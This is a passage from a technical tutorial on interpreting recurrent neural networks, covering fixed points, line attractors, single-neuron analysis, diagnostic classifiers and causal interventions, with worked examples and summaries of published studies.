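2. Start from a recorded hidden state. With the weights frozen, use gradients to adjust the state so as to minimise half the squared distance that one update would move it:

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \| F(h, x) - h \|^2$$

3. Repeat this from thousands of other recorded states, and keep the results for which $q$ is close to zero.
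4. At each fixed point $h^*$, compute the Jacobian $J$ of the update with respect to the hidden state. Near that point, the network behaves roughly like a linear one:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

5. Find the eigenvalues of $J$. Along certain directions, $J$ simply multiplies a displacement by a number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, so $\lambda^k$ of the displacement remains after $k$ steps. Writing this as $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the time constant

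$$\tau = \frac{-1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

which is the number of steps a displacement takes to shrink to about 37% of its size.

For an LSTM, $h$ has to include the cell state, since the next state depends on both. Step 3 also needs a threshold, and a common choice is $q < 10^{-8}$. At that threshold, the state moves about 0.00014 per step, so it would need about 7,000 steps to travel a distance of 1. A point that meets the threshold may not be exactly fixed, but it is close enough for a review of a few hundred words.

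If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude, the fixed point is stable and nearby states return to it. If some are larger than 1 and some smaller, it is a saddle point, which attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. If an eigenvalue is very close to 1, a displacement in that direction persists for many time steps. If eigenvalues are complex, the displacement rotates as it shrinks or grows.

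In the two-neuron network, $J$ is simply $W$, and with the blank held constant the only fixed point is (0, 0). The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, which give time constants of about 9.5 and 1.4 steps. Every state is a mixture of the two matching directions, and so is the effect of every input:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Time constant | Amount added by A | Amount added by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.25) | 0.9 | 9.5 steps | 1 | 0 |
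| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.4 steps | −1.25 | 1 |

For example, two steps after A arrives, its effect on neuron 2 is $1.25 \times 0.81 - 1.25 \times 0.25 = 0.70$, which matches its contribution in the attribution table.

### Why many histories end in one pattern

B adds only to the fast direction, so just 3% of its effect remains after five steps. After five blanks, the state is therefore very close to the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1.25), whatever inputs came before. Neuron 2 has a higher value than neuron 1 on that line, so the group has the pattern whenever neuron 1 is at least 0.8.

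Neuron 1 holds a fading count of A's, in which each A contributes $0.9^k$ after $k$ steps. One A followed by five blanks gives 0.59, which is too little, while two A's followed by five blanks give 1.12, which is enough. For all sequences that end in five blanks, a single condition on this count replaces a long list of arrangements of A's, B's and blanks. For sequences with more recent inputs, the condition must also include the fast direction, which is why the report's earlier rules based on order had so many exceptions.

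A nonlinear network can also merge histories by having several stable fixed points. Each stable fixed point has a basin of attraction, the set of states from which the network would settle there. If the input stays constant for long enough, all histories that have brought the state into the same basin end up at the same fixed point. Saddle points often lie on the boundaries between basins, where a small difference in the state can determine which fixed point the network settles at.

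### A line in sentiment networks

The best-known use of this method on a language task is by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and a simpler gated design to classify reviews as positive or negative, using 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

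In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. Before training, the activity was spread over many more dimensions. When the researchers started the network from a recorded state and gave it no input, the hidden state almost stopped moving within a few steps. They found about 500 near-fixed points, arranged along a curve aligned with the network's output weights.

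This arrangement is called a line attractor. States near the line move back towards it, and states on the line stay roughly where they are. Positive words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, negative words push it towards the other, and neutral words have little effect. The position along the line is therefore a running total of the evidence, and two reviews with entirely different words can reach the same position.

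The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a push in the slowest direction keeps about 84% of its size, while a push in either of the next two keeps only about 17%.

The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, and the errors built up over a review. Although the line explains how the network stores a total, a linearised copy of the LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

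Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in nearly all their networks, though one plain network on Yelp oscillated instead. They call the mechanism surprisingly universal, but it is less surprising given how little the task requires. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one score per word and ignores order, was 93.4% accurate on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB it beat all four recurrent networks. Since adding up word scores is nearly enough for the task, training strongly favors that method in any network.

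### How "not" changes the words after it

A running total can't explain why "not bad" is praise. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied this in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to near that of the bag-of-words model, so the GRU used word order.

They began with a toy language in which the right answer was known. Ordinary words were worth between −2 and 2, one special word doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four. In the trained network, ordinary words moved the state along a line, as before. The special words moved it off the line, to places where later words had a different effect.

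The effect of a word $x$ on the prediction is roughly

$$w^\top J_{\text{inp}}(h)\, x$$

where $w$ holds the output weights and $J_{\text{inp}}(h)$ is the Jacobian with respect to the input, computed at the current state $h$. The two-neuron network couldn't learn "not", because an input adds the same amount there whatever the state. In a GRU, $J_{\text{inp}}$ depends on $h$, so moving the state off the line can change the effect of the next word.

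To find such words in real reviews, the researchers started from a point on the line, fed in each of the 10,000 most common words and measured how much $J_{\text{inp}}$ changed. The largest changes came from words like "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "poisoning" and "worst". After "not", positive words had a less positive effect and negative words a less negative one, while both had a stronger effect after "extremely".

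The change was temporary. When only padding followed "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variation in where these words took the state, and displacement along them decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say that the influence of "not" and "extremely" therefore lasts tens of words, but with a time constant of 4.3, only about 10% of the displacement is left after ten words. The usual plot of the top two principal components showed none of this, and the researchers found it only by looking for changes in how the network responds to words.

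They then removed three of these off-line directions from the hidden state at every step. Accuracy fell to about the same level as when the words were shuffled, while removing three random directions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the network uses these off-line directions to handle word order.

They also added the same effects to a bag-of-words model, by giving certain words a fading influence on the scores of the words after them and giving extra weight to words near the beginning and end of a review. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, which closes about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. This suggests that the explanation is at least roughly right, although two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

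These results distinguish two ways an input can affect a neuron group. "Delicious" may activate the group by pushing the hidden state directly, while "not" may do little by itself but reverse the effect of the next word. A list of triggering phrases would contain both words without showing this difference.

### Clusters without matching fixed points

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied these tools to networks that identify a user's intent, such as getting a weather forecast or a song. Their main dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents, each with roughly the same number of sentences. The SNIPS networks they describe in detail had only 10 to 20 neurons.

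Each sentence's path began at zero and moved outwards, and sentences with the same intent ended close together. The researchers sorted the final states into seven clusters and computed a silhouette score, which compares a point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. On a scale from −1 to 1, the score was between 0.72 and 0.81 in the full space. The clusters were therefore well separated, though the researchers had set the number of clusters in advance.

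With an input of zeros, the four networks examined had only three to five stable fixed points each. A GRU with 16 neurons had three, along with four saddle points, although networks of that design separated all seven intents well. Most of its clusters therefore can't be places where the hidden state would come to rest. This is probably because sentences are short and the network gives its answer straight after the last word, before the state has had time to settle.

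The researchers also tried ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel in which about 74% of the sentences have the same intent. A GRU with 64 neurons was 93.7% accurate overall, but the final states for most rare intents were mixed together in one dense region. Questions about flight numbers instead formed a fairly distinct cluster, with a silhouette score of 0.56, but the output weights for that intent pointed in a rather different direction, and the network correctly identified only a quarter of them. The test set had just eight such questions, so this is only an example, but it illustrates that a clear cluster or neuron group doesn't guarantee that the output makes good use of it.

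### Where fixed points mislead

Real inputs rarely stay constant. The two-neuron network settles at (10, 10) if A is held constant and at (0, 2) if B is. If A and B alternate, it ends up switching between about (5.3, 5.6) and (4.7, 6.4), far from both of those fixed points and from the fixed point at zero. The eigenvalues still describe how the network forgets earlier inputs, but only because it is linear. In a nonlinear network, the eigenvalues can change with every input.

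The method probably suits sentiment networks because most words in a review are neutral, so an input of zeros is a fair approximation between the occasional strong words. It is a much worse approximation for a network that reads video or short commands. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe the study of changing inputs as a separate step and leave it for later. A researcher can still repeat the search with several typical inputs and see whether the fixed points move. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran a similar check with the average word vector, but that vector was so close to zero that the check was not very demanding.

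The search also misses limit cycles, which are loops of states that the network keeps repeating. For example, a single neuron with the update $h_t = \tanh(-2h_{t-1})$ has only one fixed point, 0. The eigenvalue there is −2, so any small displacement grows, and the neuron ends up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. The search would find only 0. An unstable fixed point with no stable one nearby suggests that such a loop may exist. To find a loop of two steps, one can apply the update twice and search for fixed points of this two-step update.

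Plots can also reveal loops, though some methods show them better than others. Xie and colleagues simulated neurons whose activity changed over training from settling at a point to circling in a growing loop. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, another nonlinear projection, mostly showed the growth. MM-PHATE lined up the later epochs on a single loop, as expected, because it standardises the size of the responses.

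High-dimensional activity is harder to analyze this way. In the sentiment networks, two or three dimensions held most of the variation, and only a few directions had long time constants. The ATIS network already needed nine components to cover 95% of the variation, so a two-dimensional plot left out at least seven of them. More dimensions also make it harder to know whether the search has found all the fixed points that matter, because the search starts only from recorded states.

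The matrix states of current language models are much larger, but they are simpler in one respect. When its input is constant, a Gated DeltaNet-2 layer follows the update $S_t = A S_{t-1} + k z^\top$, which is linear in the state. Each head then has exactly one fixed point unless $A$ has an eigenvalue of 1, and the time constants are exact. In ordinary text, though, $A$ changes with every token, so the time constants for one token are of little use for predicting how long the layer will retain information over a whole passage.

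## Inspecting single neurons within a group

A path through the space of hidden states can show that a group of neurons keeps a running total, but not whether one neuron holds the total while the others copy it or each neuron holds a share. A researcher has to study the neurons one at a time to find out.

### From the group to one neuron

A sensible order is to begin with what the recording already contains and finish with an experiment:

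1. Rank the neurons by their weight in the group. If the group is a direction, multiply each weight by the neuron's standard deviation, because a weight of 0.8 on a neuron that varies by 0.05 contributes less than a weight of 0.2 on one that varies by 0.5. If the group is a plain set, rank its neurons by how much their averages rise when the pattern occurs.
2. Plot each neuron's trace around the event, with one row per sequence. Neurons that move a step or two before the others are the best candidates for a cause.
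3. List the inputs and sequences that move the neuron most, both upwards and downwards. To separate an input's effect from decay, compare it with a neutral input that arrives at the same state.
4. Read the gates, if the network has them, to see when the neuron takes in a value, how long it keeps the value and when it passes it on.
5. Trace the strongest incoming and outgoing weights. In an LSTM layer of 650 neurons, each neuron receives 2,600 weights from its own layer (650 for each of the three gates and 650 for the candidate value), so only the outliers are worth following. Multiply each weight by the sending neuron's typical activity, since a large weight from a neuron that stays near zero has no effect.
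6. Silence the neuron alone by holding it at zero, run the same sequences again, and record what changes in the rest of the group and in the output.

The last step gives these final values for A, blank, B in the two-neuron network:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing silenced | 0.81 | 1.70 |
| Neuron 1 held at zero | 0 | 1.00 |
| Neuron 2 held at zero | 0.81 | 0 |

Holding neuron 1 at zero lowers neuron 2's activation by exactly the 0.70 that A contributed. Holding neuron 2 at zero leaves neuron 1 unchanged. Neuron 1 therefore influences neuron 2 but not the reverse, which matches the weights in $W$ (0.5 from neuron 1 to neuron 2, and 0 from neuron 2 to neuron 1). In a larger network, reading the weights and silencing neurons can give different results, because a weight shows only a direct connection, while silencing a neuron also removes its indirect effects through other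 neurons.

The effect of silencing neuron 1 also depends on when it is silenced. Setting it to zero only at the blank lowers neuron 2 to 1.25, because half of A's effect has already reached neuron 2 and partly decayed. Setting it to zero only at the last step does not change neuron 2, because neuron 1's influence takes one step to arrive.

### How a forget gate sets memory length

If an LSTM's forget gate stays at $f$ and nothing new enters the cell, a stored value $c$ shrinks to $f^k c$ after $k$ steps, the relation that *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) uses to study how networks learn long memories. The value halves after

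$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln f}$$

steps. Small differences near 1 have large effects:

| Forget gate | Steps until a value halves | Gate's bias, if nothing else drives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 6.9 |

The last column comes from *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020), which considers a network with no input, where the gate depends only on its constant $b_f$. This gives a rough ranking of neurons by memory length without any recordings. When the network does receive input, the paper averages each neuron's gate over a set of test sequences to get $\bar{f}$ and computes the time constant as $-1/\ln \bar{f}$.

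That average can be badly wrong for a gate that switches. If a gate stays at 1 for 19 steps and drops to 0 on the twentieth, the cell keeps its full value until the reset and then loses all of it. A constant gate with the same average, 0.95, would instead halve the value in about 14 steps. For a particular event, it is safer to multiply the gate values the network applied between the two steps of interest.

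A network can also retain a value after one neuron loses it. Another neuron may have copied the value, or several neurons may keep passing it to one another. The forget gate describes only one way that information persists over time, although it is usually the easiest to interpret.

### Quotes, brackets and line lengths

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li reported the best-known readable neurons. They trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) or the Linux kernel's source code (about 6.2 million). Then they coloured each character of a passage by the value of one LSTM cell.

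Some cells were easy to interpret. One started high at the beginning of a line and declined with every character until the next newline, so its value tracked the length of the line. Others were active inside quotation marks, inside the brackets after an "if", or inside comments and strings. Another became more active as the code's indentation deepened.

The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although gradients ran back through only 100 characters during training. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. To keep half of a value over 230 characters without refreshing it, a cell needs a forget gate of about 0.997.

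These are selected examples. The researchers do not report how many cells were readable, the quote cell's precision or coverage as a detector of quotations, or any test in which they silenced it. Their comparison with a model that sees only the last 20 characters shows that the LSTM holds long-range information somewhere. The LSTM was much better than that model at predicting newlines in *War and Peace*, which come about 70 characters apart. Its advantage on closing braces in the Linux code grew for gaps of up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank, so a cell that works over 230 characters may be one of the better cases.

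Karpathy and colleagues also counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and they call these cells nearly perfect integrators. Being above 0.9 isn't enough by itself to show that, because a stored value halves in about seven steps if the gate stays at 0.91 and in about 693 if it stays at 0.999. The output gates are more useful for choosing what to plot. They left no cell always visible in the hidden state or always hidden from it, so a plot of hidden states alone will miss part of every cell's history.

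### Chord progressions

Strobelt and colleagues looked for similar neurons with LSTMVis and rarely found them in text or biological data, apart from neurons for quotes, brackets and commas. They had more success with music, where they trained an LSTM to predict the next chord in a collection of rock and pop songs containing 219,000 chords. Some single neurons turned on at the start of a standard progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when the number of chords in between varied.

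Strobelt and colleagues show three neurons that each follow a chord progression: variants of I–V–vi–IV, which is common in pop songs; the "50s progression" I–vi–IV–V; and the opening of Pachelbel's Canon. They attribute these single-neuron patterns to the regular, repeating structure of the data. That seems plausible, since a few progressions account for much of what comes next in a pop song, so a neuron that follows one is useful most of the time. Quotes and brackets are regular in the same way. In ordinary prose, the useful features are more numerous and overlap more, so dedicating a neuron to each helps a network less.

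All of these examples rely on matching a neuron's trace to a label. If a neuron encodes something less visible, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, a researcher also needs to examine the gates and weights and run the silencing test.

### Two neurons for grammatical number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) carried out nearly the whole procedure on one network. It had two layers of 650 neurons and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The task was to choose the right verb form. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", for example, the network had to give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", despite the plural noun "cars" just before the verb.

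The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then began with silencing, which is feasible in a network of this size, and set each of the 1,300 neurons to zero in turn. Two neurons in the second layer stood out. These are the percentages of correct verb forms, where guessing would give 50 and a dash means a fall of less than 10%:

| Subject | Noun in between | Full network | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
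|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Neuron 988 matters when the subject is singular, and neuron 776 matters when it is plural. Adding an adverb before the verb gave a similar result for singular subjects, where silencing 988 lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 54.0%, and a milder one for plural subjects, where silencing 776 lowered it from 99.2% to 63.7%. On a mixed set of natural sentences, silencing 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but silencing 988 had little effect, so a researcher who tested only natural sentences would have missed neuron 988.

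When the singular subject "boy" arrives, the input gate of neuron 988 opens and its forget gate clears the old value. Over the next words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so "cars" can't overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb. The input gate is still partly open one word after the subject, and Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this lets the network handle compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

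When the subject is singular, the cell of neuron 988 holds a value below −1. The neuron's outgoing weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so the product is positive and raises the probability of those forms. It helps to look at both the highest and lowest values, because a list of only the highest would miss this neuron's main response.

### The neuron that controls their gates

Lakretz and colleagues next looked for what kept those gates open or shut. They trained a linear regression to predict how many grammatical phrases were still open at each word from the activity of all the neurons. This number normally increases with position in the sentence, so they chose a set of words for which the two were unrelated. The regression explained about 85% of the variation on new sentences, and a few neurons had unusually large weights.

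The activation of one of those neurons, 1150, rose at the subject, stayed high until the main verb even when another verb came in between, and then dropped. Its outgoing weights are consistent with this pattern. Its weights into the forget gates of the number neurons 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average of all other weights into those gates, while its weights into their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below average. A positive activation of 1150 therefore pushes both number neurons to keep their old values and block new ones, and a negative activation pushes them to update.

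The evidence for neuron 1150's role is weaker than the evidence for the number neurons. Silencing all the neurons the regression picked out reduced agreement accuracy across an intervening noun more than silencing random sets of the same size, though the result was borderline for plural subjects in the simplest such sentences ($p = 0.052$). But when the researchers silenced every neuron individually, only silencing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance, so neuron 1150 can't be as indispensable as its weights suggest. Perhaps other neurons drive the same gates when it is silenced.

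The network also encoded grammatical number in a second way that silencing single neurons couldn't reveal. In easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", silencing any one neuron made little difference. Lakretz and colleagues then found ten more neurons whose outgoing weights separated singular from plural verbs. These neurons encoded the number of the most recent noun, which matched the correct verb in easy sentences but not after "near the cars". Silencing all ten lowered accuracy in the easy sentences significantly more than silencing random sets of ten neurons, based on 1,000 such sets.

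The researchers report that their key findings also held in networks trained from other random starting points and settings. Path attribution, a different method, later identified the same two number neurons. These results make this one of the better-supported accounts of single neurons in a recurrent network, although it covers only one grammatical rule in English.

### From an orbit to six kick neurons

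Silencing each neuron works well if the researcher has a task with right and wrong answers. A network that produces its own activity has no such task, so the search has to start from the path of the whole hidden state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained such networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. The only input was random noise, 100 new numbers at every step, and the network had to produce symbols with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model.

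Their simplest model had two phases. At each step, it had a 95% chance of staying in its current phase, so phases lasted 20 steps on average. Each phase nearly always produced its own symbol. The trained network of 150 neurons had only one fixed point, where it settled when there was no noise, although one might expect a stable fixed point for each phase. With noise, its state travelled around a loop, slowing down in two places, one for each symbol.

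To see how the state got from one slow place to the other, Torre and colleagues started many short runs from each point on the loop and counted the steps until the most likely symbol changed:

| Region | Steps until the symbol changes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | The state lingers, and different noise sends it along different paths |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | A few directions become unstable |
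| Transition | Fewer than 2 | The state moves to the other cluster almost regardless of the noise |

The researchers then examined single neurons. The network uses a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a recording of the hidden state doesn't include the negative values that neurons had before the ReLU. Two sets of three neurons had a distinctive pattern before the ReLU: their values were strongly negative in the cluster that the state was about to leave, close to zero in the kick-zone, and positive during the transition. The researchers call these kick neurons, and each set handles transitions in one direction.

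A neuron whose value before the ReLU is near zero can act as a trigger because noise that averages zero can still raise its average output. Suppose the value is −0.1 and the noise adds or subtracts 0.3 with equal probability. The result is 0.2 or −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0.2 or 0, an average of 0.1. Deep inside a cluster, where the value might be −2, the same noise leaves the output at 0.

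The weights showed that kick neurons in the same set excited one another and inhibited the other set. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulated the noise. Each excited one set of kick neurons and inhibited the other.

Torre and colleagues tested this by starting pairs of runs from the same state with identical noise, so that any difference had to come from the intervention. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise to the population that drives them, trapped the state in its cluster. Doubling the activity of the kick neurons made the state overshoot the other cluster. Altering the noise to neurons outside those populations left the switching intact. They don't describe silencing three unrelated neurons for comparison, which would have helped because almost any three neurons in a network of 150 might matter somewhat.

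They found the same arrangement in networks that imitated models with more phases, though all the models were symmetrical and had at most three symbols. Recording the values before the ReLU is probably useful more widely. In the cluster that the state is about to leave, the kick neurons are at zero, so a plot of the hidden state shows them only once the transition has begun. The values before the ReLU show them approaching the threshold.

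### When a single trace misleads

Neurons like these are the exception, and most traces are harder to interpret. One reason is mixed selectivity, which means that a neuron responds to several different things or to combinations of them. Neuron 2 in the two-neuron network has it, as three short sequences show:

| Sequence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 2 minus 5/9 of neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blank | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
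| B, blank | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| blank, blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the previous input was B. Neuron 2 has the same value after A and B, and neuron 1 has the same value after B and a blank, so neither trace alone identifies B. The combination in the last column does, because the information about B lies along a direction that involves both neurons.

Theory suggests that mixed selectivity is normal in trained networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) finds that ReLU networks tend to use the same neurons for several purposes because this speeds up learning. It adds that a network with mixed neurons may still have learned well-structured features, so a neuron that is hard to interpret isn't evidence of a disorganised network.

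Some apparent mixed selectivity comes from correlations in the data. *INTENSE* (2026) attributed about 40% of the apparent cases in calcium-imaging recordings from brains to correlations between the behavioural variables. Text also has correlated features. Exclamation marks are more common in dialogue, so a neuron that responds only to being inside a quotation will also seem to respond to exclamation marks. Comparing its responses to exclamation marks inside and outside quotations would separate the two effects.

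Redundancy can cause the opposite mistake, making neurons that matter as a group look unimportant when they are silenced one at a time. Silencing one of the ten neurons that tracked the latest noun did little. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since 1,300 neurons form 844,350 pairs. Lakretz and colleagues instead chose neurons with similar outgoing weights and silenced them together.

More basically, single neurons may be the wrong parts to examine. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) points out that rotating a population of neurons changes what each one responds to but preserves the similarities between the population's states. In a linear recurrent network, if $R$ is a rotation, replacing $W$ with $RWR^\top$, $V$ with $RV$ and the output weights $w$ with $Rw$ turns every state $h_t$ into $Rh_t$. This would change the single-neuron plots but leave the computation and its output the same.

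Most recurrent networks are nonlinear, which gives their individual neurons some special status. A gate, a $\tanh$ or a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would generally change what the network does. The kick neurons, for example, work by crossing a threshold that applies to each neuron separately. *Convex Efficient Coding* proves that under certain conditions all optimal networks must have the same single-neuron responses. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that single neurons can reveal an algorithm when the constraints on a network both limit which algorithms it can learn and shape what its neurons respond to.

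How far this holds needs to be checked for each network. Researchers could sort the channels of the Sokoban-playing network by hand, but the CoinRun draft reports little success interpreting single neurons and moves on to directions.

### Testing for information that no neuron displays

If information lies along an unknown direction, a researcher can search for the direction instead of inspecting neurons. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, developed a method for this. A diagnostic classifier is a simple model that tries to predict a chosen quantity from the hidden state:

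1. Form a hypothesis about what the network keeps track of.
2. Compute the value this quantity should have at every step of many sequences.
3. Freeze the network, record its hidden states, and train a linear model to predict the value from the state.
4. Measure its accuracy on new sequences, and compare it with the accuracy for rival hypotheses.

One experiment used a GRU with 15 neurons that read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and had to give the answer. Plots of single neurons gave only hints about how the network worked. Two neurons changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but one of them had almost no weight in the output.

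The researchers therefore compared two strategies. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total of the whole expression so far, adjusting the sign of each number for the brackets around it. A recursive strategy works out the innermost brackets first and stores the unfinished outer results for later. For the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), they predict different values along the way:

| Number just read | Cumulative value | Recursive value |
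|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | 6 |

On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another classifier predicted whether the network should currently add or subtract, with 93% accuracy on expressions of this length. The network's training expressions had at most seven numbers.

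The correlation of 0.52 doesn't necessarily mean that the network partly follows the recursive strategy, because the two strategies often give the same value, as they do after the 5. The fit with the cumulative strategy was poor for expressions whose brackets accumulate on the right, and the predicted values changed smoothly where the true running total jumps. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy, which seems right.

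A classifier's weights form a direction, so they also rank the neurons, which leads back to the start of the procedure. Lakretz and colleagues found neuron 1150 this way. They also silenced the neurons selected by their weights, because a regression can divide the weight between correlated neurons almost arbitrarily.

They used a similar classifier to test whether the network encodes grammatical number the same way over time. They trained it on the network's activity at the subject, leaving out neurons 776 and 988, and applied it to every later word. Their score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for predictions that are always reversed. It stayed fairly high for a few words, then fell to about 0 at a second noun of the opposite number. The rest of the network still encoded number, but it had replaced the subject's number with the second noun's. Retraining the classifier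 at every word could have hidden this.

High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In the two-neuron network, subtracting five ninths of neuron 1 from neuron 2 recovers the previous B perfectly in the three sequences above, even though that network is untrained. A sensible comparison is therefore to try the same classifier on an untrained copy of the network and on the recent inputs alone. If it does equally well there, its accuracy on the trained network doesn't show that training taught the network to keep the information.

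Gates are harder to test with a linear classifier than hidden states that feed a linear output layer, because the network uses a gate only after multiplying it with something else. Hupkes and colleagues note that a more flexible classifier could handle this, but might compute features that the network never uses. Interpreting a GRU's gate values directly also requires checking the equations, because papers define the update gate in opposite ways. When the value is near 1, the unit keeps its old state in the equations of Hupkes and colleagues, but replaces it in those of Karpathy and colleagues.

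## Testing the explanation by changing the activity

A hidden state can contain information that the network never uses. Suppose the two-neuron network gains a third neuron, which receives the same input as neuron 1 and decays at the same rate but sends nothing to any other neuron. Its activity is identical to neuron 1's in any recording, so it predicts neuron 2's next rise equally well. But holding neuron 1 at zero lowers neuron 2's activity, and holding the new neuron at zero does not affect it.

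Trained networks have the same problem. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe (or diagnostic classifier) to predict which box a game-playing agent would push next. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, was 74%. But when they edited the hidden state to change the probe's prediction, the agent's behaviour changed to match only 5.5% of the time.

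### Four ways to edit a group

Silencing one neuron is the simplest intervention, and it extends directly to groups. There are four common kinds of edit:

- Ablation removes the group's contribution, usually by setting its values to zero or to their averages.
- Clamping holds the group at a chosen value, or within a chosen range, for several steps.
- Swapping runs the network on two sequences and copies the group's values from one run into the other.
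- Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state.

Here is each of them applied to neuron 1 at the blank in the sequence A, blank, B:

| Edit to neuron 1 | State at the blank | State after B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.81, 1.70) |
| Ablate: set to 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.25) |
| Clamp: hold at 0.9 from then on | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.90, 1.70) |
| Swap: copy the value from A,A | (1.9, 0.5) | (1.71, 2.20) |
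| Steer: add 0.5 | (1.4, 0.5) | (1.26, 1.95) |

Ablation only tests whether the network depends on the group. The other edits can test what the group's values represent, because they lead to specific predictions. If neuron 1 holds everything that distinguishes A,A from A,blank, the swap should produce the same final state as A,A,B, and it does.

To swap a direction instead of a set of neurons, one first changes coordinates:

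$$\hat{h} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q h^{\text{target}} + D\,Q h^{\text{source}}\big)$$

The matrix $Q$ transforms the state so that the group occupies a few coordinates of its own, and $D$ selects those coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $Q$ so that swapping the values of those coordinates produces the expected output.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The size of an effect means little by itself, as with the buzzsaw and box swap in the CoinRun draft. The effect of ablating a group needs to be compared with the effect of ablating other groups of the same size, and the effect of a steering vector with that of random vectors of the same length.

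An edit can also create a state that the network never reaches by itself. In the two-neuron network, setting neuron 2 to zero at the blank gives (0.9, 0). Both values occur in normal runs, but never together. Neuron 2 is 0 only if both neurons were 0 one step earlier and B did not arrive, and in that case neuron 1 must be 0 or 1.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates eventually creates unnatural states unless the set of natural states is shaped like a box aligned with the axes. They also measured shifts away from natural states for three common methods, including DAS. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the next layers, but harmful if it activates a route that the network doesn't normally use, because the edit may then give the expected result for the wrong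 reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways to detect this. They planted extra routes in four pretrained language models and made sure that no benchmark prompt activated them, so they knew which successful edits relied on a planted route. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring the distance from the edited activity to the nearest natural example did worse than guessing, with scores between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

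After the edit, their own check clamps every later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same output and measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed single neurons out of their normal ranges. It was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, as in (0.9, 0).

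It is less clear how often edits go wrong like this in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range activity, but the figure was about 30% for one restricted form of DAS on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. These models are all transformers. In a recurrent network, an edit also spreads through later time steps, so the check would have to clamp neurons at those steps too.

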